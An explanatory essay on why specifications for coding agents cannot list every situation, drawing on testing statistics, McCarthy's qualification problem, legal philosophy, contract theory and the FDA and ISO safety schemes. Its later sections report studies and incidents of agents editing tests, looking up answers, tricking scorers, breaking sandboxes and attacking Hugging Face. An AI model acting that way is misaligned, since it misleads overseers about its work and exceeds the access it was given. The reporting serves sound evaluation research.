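Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, so every known method takes an impractical amount of time on large systems. He mainly objects that a system able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee covering whatever finite system it becomes next. He relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot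 proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures.

But a system that stays on one computer can't become just any finite system, because its code occupies part of that computer's memory and each rewrite is only another state of the same finite machine. Gumbau Mezquita's objection applies to systems that can keep acquiring hardware, or to attempts to find one method for every possible system. Engineers could also restrict which rewrites they allow, which leads to the separate problem of proving things about successor systems. For a coding agent on a single machine, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires.

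### How many tests are enough?

Developers who have no proof of how a program will behave usually rely on tests, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take roughly 10^22 years.

If a program completes n independent runs without failing, its developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the program fails on each run with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. To support a bound of one failure in a million runs, developers need about three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million runs if one failure occurs.

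A bound of one failure in a million runs still allows ten failures a day if people run the program ten million times a day. If each failure deletes the only copy of someone's photographs, ten people a day could lose theirs.

The calculation also requires the test runs to resemble real use. Three million runs on laptops with no irreplaceable files provide very little evidence about the risk to the developer's wedding photographs. A large test suite isn't necessarily representative either. Sumner's suite for the Bun translation made over a million checks, but people chose them to cover particular features, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a failure rate from that number. The problem is worse if the program can behave differently under test, as Ofria's self-copying programs did when they received the inputs he always used.

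Some software has to be far more reliable than one failure in a million runs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined the targets that engineers set for systems such as aircraft controls, typically a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to an average of about 10^10 hours between failures, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but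 also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how quickly testers can run the software. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They also thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system, but simulation makes copies much cheaper today. By the rule of three, a million simulated copies would need to run without failure for about three and a half years. That is conceivable, but the result would be reliable only if the simulator were accurate. Feldt's aircraft software got its near-perfect scores because of an arithmetic error in a simulator.

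Another way to seek high reliability is to have separate teams write versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that this figure depends on the failures being independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Shared failures can also be too rare to show up in testing. If they occur once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably not reveal one, yet the system may be hundreds of times less reliable than calculated. The same doubt applies when one copy of a language model writes a program and another checks it, since both may well make the same mistakes.

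### Old tests and new versions

Test results are evidence about the version that developers tested. If they change one line after three million successful runs, the new version may fail on every input. The old runs are still some evidence about the new version, because most of the code is the same, but how much depends on what the change could affect. For example, if engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the part that selects files for deletion, the earlier evidence about that part is still valid. Without such an argument, they can't simply add the old runs to the new ones.

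Engineers have tried to predict a repaired program's reliability from the failure record of its earlier versions, using reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% as the experimenters removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, and nobody could check that the trend held for that long. The model also assumes that repairs keep improving the program, which an automatic rewrite may not do.

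Developers can save the old inputs and run them again on the new version, often with little effort. If the inputs had no influence on the rewrite, the results are good evidence of how the new version will behave. But if an agent kept revising the program until it passed on those inputs, they are no longer a fresh sample, because the program may be overfitted to them, as parts of the Kepler program were to its table.

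Frequent rewriting leaves little time to collect evidence about each version. If a program changed once a day, each version would need about 35 runs every second, all without failure, to support a failure-rate bound of one in a million before it was replaced. An agent that saves a note to itself after every job may never do two jobs as exactly the same system.

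## Why can a specification not list every situation?

Even a perfect checker, which Turing's proof rules out, could only report exactly what a clean-up program would delete before it ran. Somebody would still have to decide whether deleting it was right. The command that removes a table from a database, for example, is completely predictable, yet people still use it on the wrong tables.

### "Remove unused database tables"

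A company keeps its records in a database of 400 tables, each like a spreadsheet. An engineer asks a coding agent to "remove unused database tables". She first defines "unused" as not read or changed by any program for 90 days.

The finance team reads one table only once a year, to prepare the tax return, so she extends the period to 13 months. But the server's record of who read what resets whenever the server restarts, most recently in March, so she adds that the record must go back the full 13 months. A colleague created another table this morning for a product that launches next week. That table has no readers yet, so the rule also needs a minimum age for tables.

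Another table holds old messages to a customer who is now suing the company. Nobody has opened it for years, but the company's lawyers have put it under a legal hold, an order to preserve possible evidence. They announced the hold in a letter to the head of IT, and nothing in the database mentions it. The engineer adds a condition about legal holds. She then requires a backup of every table, so that mistakes won't matter much. The backup exists but is corrupt, so she requires a trial restoration. The restoration works, but the restored data are encrypted, and the company keeps the only key in a table that the agent is about to delete.

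Her rule also counts unused tables as used, because a nightly job reads every table to copy it. She tells the agent to ignore that job, and then has to decide whether to ignore the monthly fraud check, which also reads every table.

She could continue like this indefinitely, because each condition introduces terms that need conditions of their own. A legal hold can expire, or cover only some of the rows. Many relevant facts are outside the database, in letters, contracts and people's plans, and next year's laws may make new facts relevant. The conditions can also conflict. A privacy law might require the company to erase a former customer's details by a certain date while a legal hold requires it to keep them. Somebody then has to decide which duty comes first, and more information about the table won't settle that.

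The list of tables, however, is short. The engineer could write "keep" or "delete" beside each of the 400, which would be a complete specification for today. But she would have done most of the work herself, and the list would be out of date as soon as someone created another table.

### Bridges, leaks and sea monsters

AI researchers call this difficulty the qualification problem. The encyclopedia article *Qualification problem* defines it as the impossibility of listing every precondition for a real-world action to have its intended effect. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explains it with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of a 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank.

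Saul Amarel had shown that any position in the puzzle can be described by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes 11 crossings. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a computer can easily list them all.

McCarthy asked what justifies going from the English text to those three numbers. He imagined giving the puzzle to a "dunce", who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle neither mentions nor excludes a bridge. If you exclude bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. If you give up and show him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. Once you deal with that, he says a sea monster might swallow it. The engineer with the database has the same problem, but with realistic objections.

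You could stop the dunce's objections by adding that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. McCarthy called this cheating, because people understand the puzzle without being told these things. He also suspected that the only wording without loopholes might amount to stating Amarel's three numbers in English. But he was trying to explain common sense, and he didn't deny that such a sentence would rule out the sea monster. His example shows that you can't finish listing obstacles one at a time, because the dunce can always name another, but it leaves open whether a general statement could cover them all.

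McCarthy's solution was a form of reasoning called circumscription. It starts from a general statement, such as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it", and assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If no known fact implies an obstacle, the boat can cross. If someone then mentions a leak, that conclusion no longer follows, whereas in ordinary logic adding facts never removes a conclusion.

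Some people had suggested using probabilities instead and treating the bridge as merely unlikely. McCarthy replied that we usually settle on the normal interpretation before we think of bridges or sea monsters, let alone how probable they are. Similarly, the engineer can't estimate the chance that the agent will delete the encryption key if it hasn't occurred to her that the key is in a table.

McCarthy observed that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles but only "a rule of conjecture" in life. Assuming that nothing is wrong with a boat is harmless if you can inspect it before you get in, but deleting a database table is much riskier when an agent does it only because it knows of no reason to keep the table.

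The frame problem is closely related, but it concerns what an action leaves unchanged. As McCarthy noted, nobody tells the puzzler that rowing across a river doesn't alter the number of missionaries. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a programmer using formal logic might need nearly 100,000 such statements. The difficulty in this version of the problem turned out to be largely the number of statements. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to use one per fact: a fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action didn't make it false. That leaves 1,000 statements, although somebody still has to know every action that can change each fact.

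Wallach uses a similar name, the "frames problem", for a broader difficulty. According to Yale Scientific, he asks how a system can detect that it is in a morally significant situation, and which information matters there. Reiter's method doesn't help with those questions. An agent could predict precisely what deleting a table would change without recognising that a lawsuit makes the table important.

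### When a rule is vague, and when it is clear but wrong

Legal philosophers have studied the same difficulty in rules written for people. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". In the database, "unused" clearly applies to a table that a former employee made by mistake and never opened. It is harder to apply to an empty table when one program crashes at startup without it.

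Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't settle all such cases in advance. They don't know every future combination of facts, and they haven't fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles wanted quiet, but they may never have considered how much quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment until somebody brought a toy car. A longer list of facts would help only with the first problem. The conflict between the privacy law and the legal hold is an example of the second.

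Hart accepted that lawmakers could provide for everything in a world with a finite number of features whose combinations they knew. The missionaries puzzle is such a world, but he thought ours plainly isn't. He also recognised that people can make a rule certain by fixing the meanings of its words. If "vehicle" means anything with wheels, the rule gives an answer in almost every case, but it also bans prams. Hart therefore argues that no rule can settle every case in advance and always settle it well. This is a stronger claim than that drafting takes too much work, but it still allows that a rule could cover every case.

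Aristotle had described a different failure in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which the words of a law are clear but the result is still wrong. The messages to the customer who is suing are an example, since nobody has read them for years and they fit any sensible definition of "unused". Aristotle held that all law is general, and that on some subjects no general statement can be right in every case. The lawmaker provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle called the remedy equity, which means correcting the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present. He compared it to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to fit the stone.

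He made this claim only about some subjects, and he supported it by appealing to the variety of human affairs, not by proving it. Equity also requires someone who can work out what the lawmaker would have wanted. Rich and Waters similarly wanted programming systems to satisfy the spirit of a request.

### What economists learned from contracts

Economists have looked more closely at which gaps are unavoidable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the instructions people give to an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. The ideal is a "complete contingent contract", an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall well short. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens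 if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists have given for such gaps. The table lists several of them as they apply to the database, with a judgement on whether each makes a complete specification impossible, expensive or merely unwise.

| Reason for the gap | In the database example | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The encryption key is in a table due for deletion | More thought removes some of these gaps, but nobody can know that none remain |
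| Thinking and drafting cost too much | The engineer has a day for this job, not a month | Cost |
| The enforcer can't observe or verify the fact | The agent can't see the lawyers' letter | Impossible until someone gives the agent access |
| The parties expect to learn more and renegotiate | The engineer plans to revise the rule after a trial | Choice |
| The parties leave disputes to a third party | The agent refers doubtful tables to their owners | Choice |

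People sometimes leave a contract incomplete even when they could complete it, because they expect better information later. Similarly, an engineer can sensibly leave a gap in a specification if she will be available when the agent reaches it.

Specifying whatever is easy to measure can also be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Holmström and Milgrom's argument that a teacher paid according to test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore be better. Similarly, an agent scored on gigabytes freed may give too little weight to what the engineer couldn't score.

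Some economists think unforeseen events are less of an obstacle. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that people who can't describe future events may still be able to write an efficient contract, under certain assumptions, if they can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. The engineer could similarly write "delete a table only if losing it would cost us less than $100". This rule covers encryption keys, lawsuits and things nobody has thought of. But the agent would have to estimate the loss, and the estimate could be wrong.

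Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on moving boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court would probably read a duty of care into the contract. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms.

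The obvious fix, telling the robot to disturb its surroundings as little as possible, would sometimes be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, few people would care about the vase. The rule might be right again if the vase were sacred to those injured people. They conjecture that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, and that machines will need to learn to predict what a community would condemn. Their examples are good evidence against this rule, but they don't prove that every rule would fail.

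The comparison is imperfect because a worker has interests of her own and a court can punish her, while an agent has no wages to lose. The paper also predates today's language models, which learn from text that discusses vases and legal holds at length. Such a model may have learned about situations that its instructions leave out.

### Narrow settings

In some settings, a specification can cover every situation. Wallach grants this for simple applications, and Yale Scientific reports his example of a robot that cares for elderly people, whose designers can anticipate that a patient may refuse medication. He attributes this to the robot's limited autonomy and limited sensitivity to its surroundings. A thermostat is even simpler. It receives one number and operates one switch, so an engineer can check its response to every temperature.

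The care robot case is more complicated than Wallach's account suggests. A patient may refuse a pill because she has already taken it, because it is the wrong pill, or because the last one made her sick, and no designer will list every reason. But if the robot can only remind her, wait or call a nurse, the designers can have it call a nurse after two refusals. That is a reasonable response to all of these reasons, including those the designers never considered. This works because the robot can do very little and has a safe fallback. A coding agent with full access to a company's database can do far more, and if it works at night there may be nobody to call.

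A system may still be worth using if the situations its designers missed are rare enough or do little enough harm. Regulators of medical software and cars have built procedures around this idea.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators face a version of this problem with medical software that learns from new data, because the maker can't describe every future version when it applies for approval. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) sets out the US Food and Drug Administration's approach, in which the maker submits a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for developing and testing them, including the standards that each new version must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, those changes don't need a new application, even if software makes them automatically.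 Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

For instance, the maker of a program that assesses skin lesions might plan to retrain it on new photographs and release a new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the old one in a fresh set of test images. The FDA expects test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Changes beyond the plan, such as using the program to diagnose a different disease, generally need a new review. For minor changes that don't need a review, the maker mainly has to keep records.

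The plan lists permitted changes, not every patient the software will be used on. Any other significant change goes back to people at the FDA, so the plan covers even changes that nobody predicted. The law also prevents gradual drift. Many makers win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA cleared or approved, not the version as later changed under the plan.

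The FDA's 2025 reissue of the guidance keeps the three-part plan, and regulators are extending the approach. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's priorities for 2026 included finalising similar guidance for medical devices in general. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reports that AI is again among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

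### Planning for unknown hazards

Cars can meet situations that their specifications don't list. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers dangers that arise even when no part of a car has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. In another, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. Under the standard, this gap is an "insufficiency of specification", which may be known or unknown at any given time.

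ISO 21448 has separate clauses on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. Engineers can't test unknown scenarios one by one, but they can estimate how often cars run into dangerous ones. One of ISO's example targets is a set number of hours of driving with no hazardous behaviour. The rule of three applies to such a target, with hours of driving in place of program runs.

The standard also gives engineers ways to limit what they need to anticipate. They can restrict an automated system to certain conditions, such as motorways in good weather, and give it a fallback state that reduces the risk when it can't complete a trip. Makers then watch for incidents after the cars are on sale. The draft of a second edition reached a new stage on 3 July 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The 2022 edition applies in the meantime.

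Both schemes assume that nobody can list every situation, but neither concludes that the product must therefore make moral judgements. Instead, people judge in advance how much risk is acceptable. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The schemes are good evidence that engineers can manage unlisted situations without relying on the product's moral judgement, at least for products with a definite purpose. They are weaker evidence about a coding agent that may clean a database and then write a payroll program, because nobody has test data that represent all its future work.

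### Listing cases and stating a rule

Suppose that whether the company should keep a table depends on 30 yes-or-no facts. Those facts can combine in 2^30 ways, just over a billion, and nobody will write out the right answer for each. But the one-line rule "keep any table under a legal hold" covers half of those combinations, and "delete nothing" covers all of them, as well as any that involve a 31st fact nobody has thought of. Like the cache-folder rule, both cover cases that nobody listed. Hart's and Aristotle's arguments support only the claim that a rule covering every case will sometimes give a bad answer.

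How much that matters depends on what the rule is for. A specification of the whole task has to identify the right tables to delete, but a constraint only has to prevent unacceptable results, even if it is too cautious about many tables. For example, the engineer could forbid the agent to delete anything and have it rename each apparently unused table for her to review after 13 months. The tax records, the evidence for the lawsuit and the encryption key would be preserved for those 13 months, whether or not she had thought of them. If a program crashed because it couldn't find its table, she could change the name back.

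But the rule would free no disk space in the meantime. It also depends on inaction being safe, so it would fail completely if the privacy law required the company to erase a table within 30 days.

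## What do coding systems do where their instructions leave a gap?

No matter how many conditions the engineer adds to her rule about unused tables, a coding agent will eventually reach a table that none of them fits. Researchers have measured what coding systems do in such gaps, and companies have published accounts of some cases that went badly. Both tend to call the results cheating or reward hacking, although the failures are quite different from one another.

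In the laptop clean-up, if the agent deletes the wedding photographs because nobody mentioned them, its specification had a gap. If it makes the test report 20 more gigabytes of free space without freeing any, it has gamed the test. If the developer wrote "don't touch my photographs" and the agent deleted them anyway, it disobeyed a plain instruction. A fuller specification could have prevented the gap or the gaming, but not the disobedience, because the necessary sentence was already there. Disobedience matters for safety, but it isn't evidence that complete instructions are hard to write.

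### Repairs that deleted the problem

Program repair systems were passing tests without fixing the program well before language models could write useful code. GenProg had no specification except its tests, and it once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that GenProg had correctly fixed only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 defects with reported patches, none of the patches gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs. Some test scripts had accepted wrong output because they checked only that the program exited without an error code. The other 18 defects had a patch that gave the right output on those inputs, but for 16 of them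 the patches were still wrong.

GenProg produced 110 patches that passed the tests, and 104 of them amounted to a single deletion. For example, a patch could stop a program from crashing on a certain type of image by removing the code that opens those images, and it would pass if no test checked that they still open. Some real patches removed important checks and created new security holes.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. GenProg's ability to make more complicated changes gave it no advantage here, and most of its apparent success came from gaps in the tests.

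When Qi and colleagues filled those gaps by correcting the scripts and adding tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced no patches at all. They suspected that its search space contained few correct repairs. A later system, Prophet, correctly fixed 14 of the defects by learning from past human repairs which changes tend to be right. The programmers who had fixed the same defects by hand usually changed or added logic instead of removing it. They knew what the programs were for, so they could fix them even with tests that were far too weak for GenProg.

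### Tests that contradict the request

Language models have much more of that context because they have learned from an enormous amount of human code and discussion. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether this context stops models from gaming tests. They took tasks from two standard coding benchmarks and altered the tests so that an agent could pass only by violating the task description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while the altered test requires the function to reject 7. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed one expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it.

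GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. Agents often edited the tests. They also wrote special cases for the tested input, or counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time.

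Most of this cheating broke explicit instructions. In the SWE-bench runs that produced those figures, the agents had instructions not to modify the tests, not to tailor the code to them, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which broke the clearest of these rules.

The experiments also varied the wording of the instructions. The loosest version asked the agent to follow the description and pass every test, without specifying which took priority. With loose wording like this, GPT-5 gamed as many as 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When a few sentences in the instructions required it to stop and explain any inconsistency, it gamed 1%. A similar change on the SWE-bench tasks reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, so incomplete instructions explain much less of its behaviour on large projects.

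Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person, much as the care robot can call a nurse, worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's rate of gaming the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the gaming by the OpenAI models therefore seems to have happened because they had no acceptable way to fail.

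Most users who supply tests supply ones that can be passed. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *SpecBench*. They gave agents a written description and visible tests that checked each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that used the same features together. A spreadsheet program, for example, might pass one test for sorting and another for filtering but scramble the rows when someone sorts a filtered list. Every leading agent scored at or near the maximum on the visible tests, but agents still failed some of the hidden ones.

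Zhao and colleagues treat the size of that gap as a measure of reward hacking. It could also reflect ordinary incompetence, since an agent may try to build the whole program and fail. They found larger gaps in smaller models, which fits either explanation. In both cases, a user who has only the visible tests gets an unfinished program that appears complete.

### Agents that look up the answer

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, avoids contradictory tests because an agent can reasonably treat a task with contradictory tests as broken, repair it and tell the user. It instead gives agents tasks that appear possible, along with a shortcut. In the software tasks, the agent must fix a fault from its description, but the project's version history contains the fix that programmers eventually made.

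The prompts make clear that the agent should do its own work, but they mostly don't list forbidden shortcuts. Phan and colleagues compare this to a job interview, where candidates know not to cheat even though nobody lists every way to do it. Honest work is what contract lawyers would call an implied term, so the study tests what agents do when their instructions don't mention particular shortcuts.

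The table covers seven of the nine agents in the study. It shows the share of software tasks on which each agent searched for the existing fix, and its average score across ten categories of task, from mathematics to board games.

| Agent | Software tasks | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
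| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the fix in the software tasks, but it cheated in every episode of several other categories. The study doesn't establish why. OpenAI may have trained it not to take this well-known shortcut in code, and the training may not have carried over to writing competitions or client reports. If so, that would be a reason to doubt that agents can be fixed one listed case at a time.

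Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work could lower cheating rates substantially, but it didn't reliably prevent cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was higher after the request for its own work. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission because using that work would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the file with its next command. The model had already worked out what the manager wanted, so a longer specification wouldn't have given it any new information.

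Newer models don't necessarily cheat less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) checked passing solutions from five sets of agent tasks for deliberate exploitation. Among models released before Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, violations generally became more common with newer releases, though not at every step. For each company, the comparison used only tasks that all of its compared models had appeared to pass. But the researchers didn't standardize the agents' access to version history and the internet, so differences in set-up may explain some of the rise.

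Removing the answer doesn't stop agents from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui had cut off the network and removed every later version from each project's history, but nearly every model still searched for the fix. They typically tried to solve the task themselves first, turned to the history when they got stuck, and sometimes then searched the rest of the disk. Such searches were rare on easier problems. Gui attributes the habit to training on tasks whose answers had leaked. This is plausible, but records of already trained models at work can't establish how they acquired it.

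Gui's count probably includes some innocent searches. Gui puts looking through installed libraries and header files in the most serious category, but several of the 20 tasks involve missing headers or faulty links to a library, and a programmer might well look there to fix them. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke the behaviour.

The choice of task matters a great deal. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), 14 models made 2,912 attempts at long engineering tasks, and the researchers gave a zero to any attempt in which intentional cheating had reached the submitted work. This changed only eight scores, though agents cheated more often than that, because some other cheating attempts had already scored zero. The result suggests that cheating rarely improved scores in a benchmark that wasn't designed to encourage it. The methods for detecting cheating are also crude, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*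 (2026) warns that studies often depend on a second language model to read an agent's reasoning and decide whether it cheated.

These uncertainties can make a measurement of something else unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because this left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

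METR considers none of these figures robust. Its definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids, so the results mix gamed tests with disobedience. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Judging the model only by which tests passed would have given it a time horizon over twenty times as long as METR's standard method did.

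### Code that works but isn't secure

Security provides cleaner evidence of what agents do when a specification leaves something out, because an agent usually gains nothing by writing insecure code. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a web page where customers can download their invoices. The agent writes a program that fetches the invoice whose number appears in the page's address. Every customer who clicks on a link receives the right invoice, so the program does what she asked. But a customer who changes the number in the address can read somebody else's invoice. The owner never said that customers mustn't see one another's invoices, because it didn't occur to her that she needed to.

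*BAXBENCH* (2025) gave models 392 tasks of this general kind, each asking for the part of a web application that runs on the server, and then attacked the results. About half of the working programs were open to attack. Those models are now old, but later studies of coding agents have found the same pattern. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable weaknesses in over 70% of the agent-written code that otherwise worked. ("Vibe coding" means describing what the software should do and leaving the rest to an agent.)

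The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) takes 150 situations in which real software had a vulnerability and turns each into three requests, for a single function, a file and a change across a whole project. None of the 450 requests mentions the vulnerability or how to avoid it. Code from six leading models usually worked but was rarely secure. The *Agent Security League*, a ranking by Endor Labs, which sells security tools, shows a similar pattern. In mid-2026 its highest score for working code was 84.9%, while its highest for secure code was 24%.

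These percentages don't apply to generated code in general. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* builds every task around a known danger, and many programs contain nothing worth attacking. The figures also don't establish that agents are worse than human programmers, who make these mistakes too and introduced many of the vulnerabilities.

The dangers were also foreseeable. An experienced reviewer could have told the shop owner to check that each invoice belongs to the customer who requests it. This one rule would cover every invoice she ever issues. The studies are good evidence that people leave out important requirements and that agents often fail to supply them, but they don't show that nobody could have written those requirements. *BAXBENCH* even included prompts that listed each task's possible vulnerabilities in advance. This comparison is useful for researchers, but a shop owner who could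 write such a list would already have done much of the security work. General reminders are easier to write, but *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* found that current prompting methods weren't adequate.

### The Hugging Face incident

Real incidents can show that something is possible and sometimes why it happened, but they can't show how often to expect it, because nobody knows how many ordinary jobs agents finished without trouble for each one that made the news. A benchmark can give a rate, such as an agent gaming 54 tasks in every 100, because the total number of tasks is known.

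The largest incident so far took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had put the agents on separate machines it believed were isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around those controls and set up a shared message board. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

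The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that most of this was an attempt to game a test. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the test's answers without doing the tasks. But they had read that the scorer might also check how they got the answers, and the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

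The agents also crossed limits that some of them had identified. One paused after observing that its instructions were to exploit the assigned program, not Hugging Face. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, apparently treating this as permission. Others refused to take part. The instructions didn't specifically mention Hugging Face, but these agents still recognised that the company was out of bounds.

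OpenAI's set-up contributed a good deal to the incident. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Like the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, these agents rarely gave up on problems they couldn't solve. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it gives customers. When it later ran the same evaluation with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions, a model tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what a customer's agent will do, but it is strong evidence of how far capable agents can go in pursuit of a score when their operators leave the controls weak.

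METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July but didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of the safeguards comes from OpenAI.

### A public post and a deleted database

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a smaller case. One of the company's internal models was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post to GitHub.

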